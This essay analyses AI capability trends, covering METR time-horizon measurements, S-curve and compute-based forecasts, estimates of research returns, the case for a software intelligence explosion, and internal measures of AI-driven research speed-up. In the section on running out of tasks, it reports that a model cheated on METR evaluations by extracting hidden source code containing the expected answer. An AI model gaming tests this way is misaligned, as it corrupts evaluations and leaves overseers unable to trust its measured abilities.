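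The old tasks had shown an acceleration too. In August 2025, before the revision, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for even faster progress, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by that August.

Estimates of human time are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error depended on task length,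 for example because METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

### Running out of tasks

Measurement has become harder as AI has improved. The revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a task length of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart.

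Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. In November, METR's estimate for the best public models was up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks. If the old and new tasks are comparable, her January forecast was good, and the jump early in the year was partly noise or partly progress that came earlier than expected.

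Some models also cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. With the same method, the cost would double each time the time horizon doubled.

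### Whether the logarithmic scale produces the straight line

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where only exponential growth appears as a straight line. If horizons had grown by one hour each year, for example, the line would flatten over time. METR also estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the estimates to rise steadily over time. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

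However, the logarithm matters in an earlier step, because METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. The assumption roughly held for most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. An AI therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

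They also estimated each model's ability directly, using a method like the Elo ratings of chess engines, with tasks as the opponents. After a simple rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons. Progress is therefore steady even without converting it into human time, with ability rising by equal amounts. These equal gains become exponential growth in hours because each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty.

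This conversion works well for METR's software tasks and less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time humans took on a task poorly predicted whether AI would succeed in METR's own study of video understanding and in another study of a broad range of work tasks. In those fields, a doubling of the time horizon would be weak evidence about ability.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, he argues, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no basis. That is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of general capability. But a forecast that AI will complete week-long software tasks by a certain date can still be right or wrong, because it doesn't require such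 a scale.

### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data fitted a curve that levels off. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had been the best at their release, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where time horizons start to grow by fewer minutes each month, was 6 June 2025.

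The S-curve was fitted to time horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits a line to their logarithms, which gives an exponential in minutes. In minutes, a 10% error on a model with a 173-minute horizon counts more than a hundred times as much as a tenfold error on one with a ten-second horizon. The S-curve's fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models, which had improved by roughly equal amounts. It missed the observed horizons by about five minutes on average, while METR's exponential missed them by 18. METR hadn't chosen its exponential to minimise errors in minutes, so the comparison favours the S-curve.

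Ge and colleagues don't give the level at which the curve flattens, but an S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR estimated 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these figures puts the ceiling at roughly three to four hours.

AI passed that level almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in their data, had a horizon of almost five hours on METR's old tasks, although the lower bound of its confidence interval was under two hours. Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded the ceiling in early 2026, since even the lower bound of its interval was 5.3 hours.

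Ge and colleagues had more confidence in a second model, which treats the time horizon as the product of two S-curves. One curve represents the basic abilities a language model gets from general training, and the other represents its ability to reason through a problem in writing before answering. They estimated that basic abilities had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

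This version also turned out too low, as did the trend it was meant to challenge. That trend, starting from one hour in March 2025 and doubling every seven months, would have reached a horizon of less than five hours in July 2026. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that in February 2026.

The general idea behind the model still holds, although its forecast failed. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points can keep growing fast long after the earliest curves have levelled off. Growth gradually slows as each curve passes its inflection point, unless someone adds a new one. They present their analysis as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and say that judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the field. Researchers on matrix multiplication likewise couldn't infer from their records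 whether a better method existed.

### Three measures that sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks into one score), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and compared their predictions with the next six months of data. It then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the process.

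The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the trend best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML V2, however, a single straight line predicted the results best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may show no speedup because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a change. The three measures that do show a speedup focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on tasks without such checks may have been slower.

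The test was better at finding acceleration than at finding a slowdown, because six of the eight curves could only grow steadily or speed up. The pair of lines could have shown reasoning models improving more slowly than earlier models, but it showed them improving faster.

A faster trend for reasoning models might still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers. If a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, while the compute used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 16-fold a year, that share rises to 4%, 16% and then 64% in three years. After that, reinforcement learning can hardly grow faster than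 the total. METR's figure for November 2026 still equated to tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues argue that time horizons and compute rise together, and that a slowdown in one would slow the other. Their model has three steps:

1. The time horizon is a power of effective compute. They estimate the exponent at 0.454, so doubling effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 1.37.
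2. Better methods come from experiments, and experiments need compute. In the long run, the efficiency of methods grows r times as fast as compute for experiments, where r is the returns parameter from the growth equation.
3. Compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. The time horizon therefore grows 0.454 · (1 + r) times as fast as compute.

One cited estimate of r at OpenAI is 0.95, which means the time horizon doubles about 0.89 times for each doubling of compute. If compute quadruples every year, which is two doublings, the time horizon doubles 1.77 times a year, or once every 6.8 months. That is close to METR's original trend. If compute only doubled every year, the time horizon would take 13.6 months to double.

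With an exponent of 0.454, added compute improves the time horizon far more than it improves loss. By Lu's figures, 60,000 times as much compute would halve the excess loss. If the power law held that far, the same increase would multiply the time horizon by nearly 150.

To test the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained every size in much the same way. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Part of the levelling disappeared when they adjusted for the larger Llama models having been trained on no more text than the smaller ones. They inferred the time horizon of most of these models from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

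They then combined the model with OpenAI's spending projections. If compute growth slowed as projected, AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI would reach the easier ones before compute growth slowed. When they also allowed for the levelling off in their data, the delay in reaching a 50% success rate on one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

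The forecast assumes that only compute limits the development of better methods. In a version that includes human researchers, halving the growth rate of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more compute.

The projected slowdown is more than a year away, so nobody can yet check the predicted delays. But the recent acceleration is hard to reconcile with the model. For task length to double every 3.6 months with the same factor of 0.89, compute would have to grow nearly 14-fold a year, much faster than any estimate above. Reasoning models probably changed the relationship between compute and task length. If that change continues, slower growth in compute might delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues expect. If it was a one-off gain, their original relationship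 might return, starting from a higher level.

### Why longer tasks might come faster

There is also an argument that growth in time horizons should speed up even if AI improves at a steady pace, because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose every step of a task has to succeed. An AI that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% accuracy this rises to 138 steps, and at 99.75% to 277. The second improvement in accuracy is half the size of the first, yet each doubles the length of the task. Ge and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and others in which shrinking gains in single-step accuracy produced exponential growth in the length of tasks that models could carry out.

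That accounts for exponential growth but not for acceleration. For time horizons to accelerate, each doubling of task length must require less new ability than the last. This seems plausible for long tasks. Going from a minute of independent work to a day's work may require many new skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, but someone who can run a one-month project can probably run a two-month one. An AI that had learned these skills could apply them to tasks of almost any length.

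Even a small effect of this kind would matter a great deal. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon would become infinite within three years, because 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on adds up to 36 months. The hyperbola, one of the curves Epoch AI tested, also reaches infinity at a definite date. No measured time horizon could be infinite, but an AI that could do any software project a person can would effectively have an infinite one.

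The argument requires difficulty to level off as tasks get longer, which can be tested against Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty estimates. Something like this happened between 2 and 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length, up to the longest tasks in the set. The data therefore don't support the argument so far, although they contain few long tasks and even fewer with measured human times. Nguyen and Fithian see no particular reason for the pattern to hold for longer tasks, where difficulty might level off or rise more steeply.

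Real work may also demand skills that METR's tasks leave out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time-horizon estimates with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

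The comparison is indirect because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and four months is a short period for measuring a trend. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would need another year and a half to complete tasks at OpenAI as long as the METR tasks the estimates imply it can already complete, and longer if progress on real work is slower.

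## Measured returns to research effort and the effect of automated researchers

Forecasts of compute and task length mostly assume that people will keep doing the research. If AI systems take it over, research effort will depend on how good AI already is, and each improvement could help produce the next. Whether progress would then speed up or fade depends mainly on the returns parameter r, the number of doublings of output from each doubling of cumulative research effort.

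### Estimating r from two series

Estimating r requires a data series for output, such as the efficiency of a chess engine, and one for effort, such as the number of people working on it. In their survey, Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to estimate r from these data.

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson do the same for algorithms in general in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

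This shortcut works only on the steady path, where effort and output both grow at constant rates. In the earlier example, the number of programmers stayed at ten, so the shortcut would divide by zero and make r infinite, although its true value was 1.

A second method takes the logarithm of the growth equation:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ + λ · ln R − β · ln A

A linear regression can then find the best-fitting values of λ and β. It needs a lot of data, because yearly growth rates are noisy and negative rates have no logarithm.

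Erdil and colleagues add two methods that treat progress as partly random. The efficiency of Stockfish, for example, drifted upwards with small fluctuations and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. The researchers model drift, fluctuations and jumps, and estimate the λ and β that make the observed path most likely. When data are scarce, a Bayesian version also uses prior beliefs about plausible values.

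Eth and Davidson report the central estimates that Epoch AI's researchers reached for five fields. The last column shows what each implies if λ is 1:

| Field | r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
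| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the value for the field most relevant to modern AI could be above or below 1. Eth and Davidson add that this range doesn't account for errors in the measure of effort, the number of researchers in the field.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Records of research effort always leave some of it out. The ten programmers had put in 100, 300 and 700 person-years by the time they had doubled their program's speed once, twice and three times. Going from 300 to 700 is 1.22 doublings of effort for one doubling of speed, so an analyst would estimate r at 0.82. To get the true value of 1, the analyst would have to add 100 person-years to each total for the work that produced the original program.

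Leaving out some research effort can also make r look too high, if the omitted effort grows faster than the effort counted. Suppose AI software becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers grows 1.65-fold. Counting only researchers gives an r of 2.2. If progress depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, and that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, combined effort grows 2.7-fold and r is 1.1. Counting only researchers also leaves out spending on data, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it.

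The estimate of r also depends on which people are counted. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues see a case both for counting only those who work on the leading engines and for counting everyone who works on game-playing programs. If the narrow group grew from 10 people to 1,000 while the broad one grew from 10,000 to 40,000, and efficiency rose 64-fold, r would be 0.9 using the narrow count and 3 using the broad one.

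Measuring research effort by spending avoids the problem of how to count part-time and junior researchers, but makes the measure depend on pay. When a field is already large, doubling its budget may raise salaries instead of doubling the work done. Dividing spending by wages corrects for part of this, though not if new hires are less productive than the average researcher.

Output can be as hard to measure as effort, especially total factor productivity, which economists infer from a model instead of observing. Estimates of it depend on how economists value education, how they divide income between labour and capital, and whether they trust the official statistics.

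Time lags between effort and results have little effect on estimates of r while both grow steadily, since a two-year delay leaves the growth rates unchanged. But when effort suddenly grows faster, lags make r look too small. If growth in effort doubles from 20% to 40% a year and the results take two years to arrive, r will look half its true size for those two years. AI research has expanded so quickly that this could easily have happened.

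The exponents λ and β are also hard to estimate separately, because effort and output have usually grown together. Suppose effort grows at 10% a year and output at 20%. The values λ = 1 and β = 0.5 fit perfectly, but so do λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, and both pairs give an r of 2. But if effort suddenly rose tenfold, progress would become ten times as fast in the first case and only 2.5 times as fast in the second.

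Estimates from national data vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85 and of φ from 0.02 to 1.44. Since β is 1 − φ, β ranges from −0.44 to 0.98. A negative β would mean that improvements get easier to find.

Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure of research effort should, at a minimum, make the growth equation fit the data better than setting λ to 0, which ignores effort. Often no available measure meets this standard. This is a more serious problem than a wide error range, because the data alone then can't confirm that more research brought more progress.

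Researchers estimate r in fields where they can measure progress, and these may be fields that progressed a lot. One study that Eth and Davidson cite followed many families of algorithms over several decades, and close to half had hardly become more efficient on large problems.

### When better software does the research

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the number of chips never changes. Let A be the amount of research work a chip can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = k · A, where k is a constant. The growth equation, with its constant θ, becomes

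growth rate of A = θ · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = θk^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the times in months are:

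| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6.0 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 12 | 192 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 372 |

With β = 0.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so something would have to stop the process before then. With β = 2, A rises by the same amount every year, and the fifth doubling alone takes 16 years. A human team of fixed size would do worse in every column, with each doubling taking 1.4, 2 or 4 times as long as the last, depending on the column.

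For a given r, λ determines how sharply growth speeds up. If an r of 2 comes from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, each doubling shortens by only 13%, and the 41 months become almost eight years. With the GATE model's values of r = 1.25 and λ = 0.4, each doubling shortens by about 5%. When r is slightly above 1, growth could therefore look much like ordinary exponential growth for a long time.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

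Eth and Davidson use this model to ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without any new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. If the first doubling takes 2 papers and the next two take 6 and 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If they need only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and growth becomes infinite after eight months.

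Their argument has five premises:

1. Once AI can do every task in AI research, companies will be able to run it in huge numbers. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years probably millions. Software might then double in efficiency every month or two.
2. Software is already improving fast. Eth and Davidson take a doubling time of about six months, between the eight-month estimate for training and an estimate of about four months for running models.
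3. r is above 1. Starting from the estimates by field, they allow up to a factor of two for improvements made after training and up to another two for new capabilities. Their best guess is 1 to 4.
4. A fixed supply of chips would slow research without stopping the acceleration. They lower r to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, and expect the time needed for training runs to cause only delays.
5. The limits are far away. Humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and AI companies will use far more computation to train such a system than a human brain performs while growing up.

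They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, and that nobody can be confident either way. Progress could be fast even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings would bring about a 30-fold improvement in less than a year. If r were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

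The third premise is the weakest as stated. The factors of two are guesses, and together they could raise r from 0.8 to 3.2. To include new capabilities, Eth and Davidson count an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. That is the right definition for the feedback loop, but nobody has measured improvements that way. The image-recognition estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

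### Compute for experiments

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. How much a fixed supply of chips would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking and computing count equally, research effort is

R = [½ · labour^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · compute^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This table shows how much research effort rises when cognitive labour increases and compute stays the same:

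| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold | none |
| 10,000-fold | 2,550-fold | 100-fold | 2.00-fold | none |

If σ is below 1, research soon reaches a limit no matter how many AI researchers there are. Even if σ is 1, effort rises only with the square root of A, so growth speeds up only if r, measured against people and compute together, is above 2.

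Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI companies of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Their second model accounted for the increasing compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the largest models. In that model σ was close to zero, which suggests that compute would prevent an explosion. Their data on research compute and wages were too limited to settle which model is right.

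Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. Automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop it once the result is clear. They could extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Or they could work on prompting and fine-tuning, which need few large experiments.

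These replies work only if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best ones in use, a company with a fixed supply of chips would use better methods to train a better model with the same compute, and a full-scale test would take as much compute as before. The number of tests per year would stay the same, which would break the feedback loop.

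Automated researchers and their experiments would also compete for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for running automated researchers and compute for experiments as separate bottlenecks, either of which can weaken the link from better AI to faster research. In Eth and Davidson's example with papers, all the chips run researchers, leaving none for experiments.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute its researchers used for one kind of training on these models fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. This quick reallocation is weak evidence that the company had more research ideas than compute to test them, though it doesn't show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

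### Scale, training time and ceilings

Scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer also inflate estimates of r for a world with a fixed supply of chips. If the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency fell from 2.7-fold to 1.7-fold once compute stopped growing, while research effort grew as before, r would fall by almost half, for example from 1.4 to 0.75.

Another correction, about as large, would raise r. Most estimates of r for AI software assume a threefold gain a year, but Epoch AI points out that Eth and Davidson consider this too low. A tenfold gain would double r. Epoch AI considers the net effect of the two corrections unclear, because the evidence for scale-dependence is shaky and automated researchers might find ways around scale-dependence.

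Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this objection. They write that past increases in compute may each have opened up a new set of easy improvements that nobody had looked for at that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to keep searching the old set, and r could fall faster than in the historical data.

Training time is less of an obstacle in principle. A leading model takes months to train, but efficiency gains can shorten later runs, so this doesn't necessarily rule out doublings every few days. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. The acceleration can continue if each run is shorter than the last. But shortening runs means giving up some improvement in the models, so each generation would contribute less to the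 next.

Even if software efficiency has a ceiling, an explosion can happen before software reaches it. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, software would become about a thousand times as efficient in 40 months, so a ceiling at that level would stop progress only after most of the acceleration had happened. Difficulty might also rise gradually. If β started at 0.5 and rose by 0.2 with each doubling, the doublings would take 12, 8.5, 6.9, 6.4, 6.9, 8.5 and 12 months. Progress would speed up and then slow down, but software would still become 128 times as efficient in about five years.

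We can only guess how far away the ceiling is. The comparison with human learning suggests plenty of room for improvement, but a brain may not be a good guide to what today's chips can do. Experts have misjudged such limits before, including the minimum number of operations needed for matrix multiplication.

### Tasks that still need people

All of this assumes that AI can do the whole job of a researcher. If agents find only the easier improvements, as they do in the apple-picking model and mostly did on the NanoGPT speedrun, running more of them soon adds very little. That would fit the lack of acceleration in METR's public records up to August 2026. The later advance in matrix multiplication shows that AI isn't confined to easy problems, but one success on a well-defined problem doesn't mean it can also choose which problems to work on.

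Even a small share of work that only people can do could limit the speed-up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Kellogg economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the growth equation) divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. He shows that how much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly weak tasks hold back the rest.

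Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If AI is ten times as cost-effective as people on its half, the same budget buys 2.3 times as much progress. If AI is 100 times as cost-effective, the budget buys 3.3 times as much, and however good AI becomes, the gain never exceeds 4 times. Further improvements in AI have less and less effect because nearly all the money already goes to the people doing the other half.

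*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar limit for a fixed number of human researchers, L, with unlimited compute. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is below 1, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Limit if σ is close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times L | 2 times L |
| 90% | 100 times L | 10 times L |
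| 99% | 10,000 times L | 100 times L |

The limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last tasks, so research could speed up only modestly for years and then very suddenly. The limit also means that making existing AI cheaper to run can't substitute for AI learning to do new tasks. The toy model omits this distinction because it assumes that AI can do every task from the start.

### Measurements inside AI companies

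OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use AI. According to the September report, coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked until June 2026, but by mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at list prices, up from a modest amount in January. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025.

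An agent workday may be worth much more or much less than a human one, so these figures can't be used as research effort in the growth equation without converting them. OpenAI also warns that its compute grew substantially over the same period, which could explain some of the extra experiments. Humans also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

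A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added measures of research output, including OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its finding that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 13% in March. It also reports that success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In the task-based models, the weakest areas would hold back the rest.

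Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum commentary on the November charts, notes that researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per person had almost levelled off. This would be expected if compute had become the bottleneck. It could also mean that researchers were running larger or better-chosen experiments, which would not show up in a simple count.

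The most direct measurement of faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

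Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

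Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

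Such a speed-up is mainly evidence about λ, whereas r also depends on β. Suppose research effort quadruples and then stays constant. If λ = 1, progress immediately becomes four times as fast, whatever the value of β. It returns to its old rate after a 16-fold improvement if β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement if β is 1, and a twofold improvement if β is 2. The three cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, counts the absence of strong diminishing returns so far among METR's central findings, but a year of data would probably be too little to reveal them.

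Points on the capabilities index have no fixed relation to research output, so gaining points twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean A is growing twice as fast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless changed its predictions sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If λ were 0.4, for instance, it would take 3.8 times as much research effort. They then used several methods to forecast when AI could replace the best human AI researchers:

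| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

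The first four methods extend trends without feedback from automation, so they contain no information about r. The last one includes that feedback, but it takes the possible values of r and the other parameters from the existing model and discards the simulations that don't match the observed speed-up. Many combinations of parameters can produce the same speed-up of 1.7. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The February forecast therefore comes from the few simulations left in a model that had just made a bad prediction, and Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why it was wrong.

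The group's previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), left its forecasts nearly unchanged in August. It proposed extrapolating the part of the speed-up above 1, though for coding and not for research as a whole. One version of the November forecast assumes an overall speed-up of 1.2 in May. On that assumption, the excess over 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, and the same proportional growth over the next six would bring the speed-up to about 3.5. Two points are very little to base a forecast on, and both are rough estimates.

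The group estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic is five months ahead of AI 2027, its 2025 scenario. Naam finds that AI is behind the scenario on the length of tasks it can complete. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's figures are more than 100 times what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. These findings could both be right, because agents can make a company's research much faster by doing many short tasks under supervision. But the feedback loop in Eth and Davidson's model starts only when agents can do the long tasks as well.
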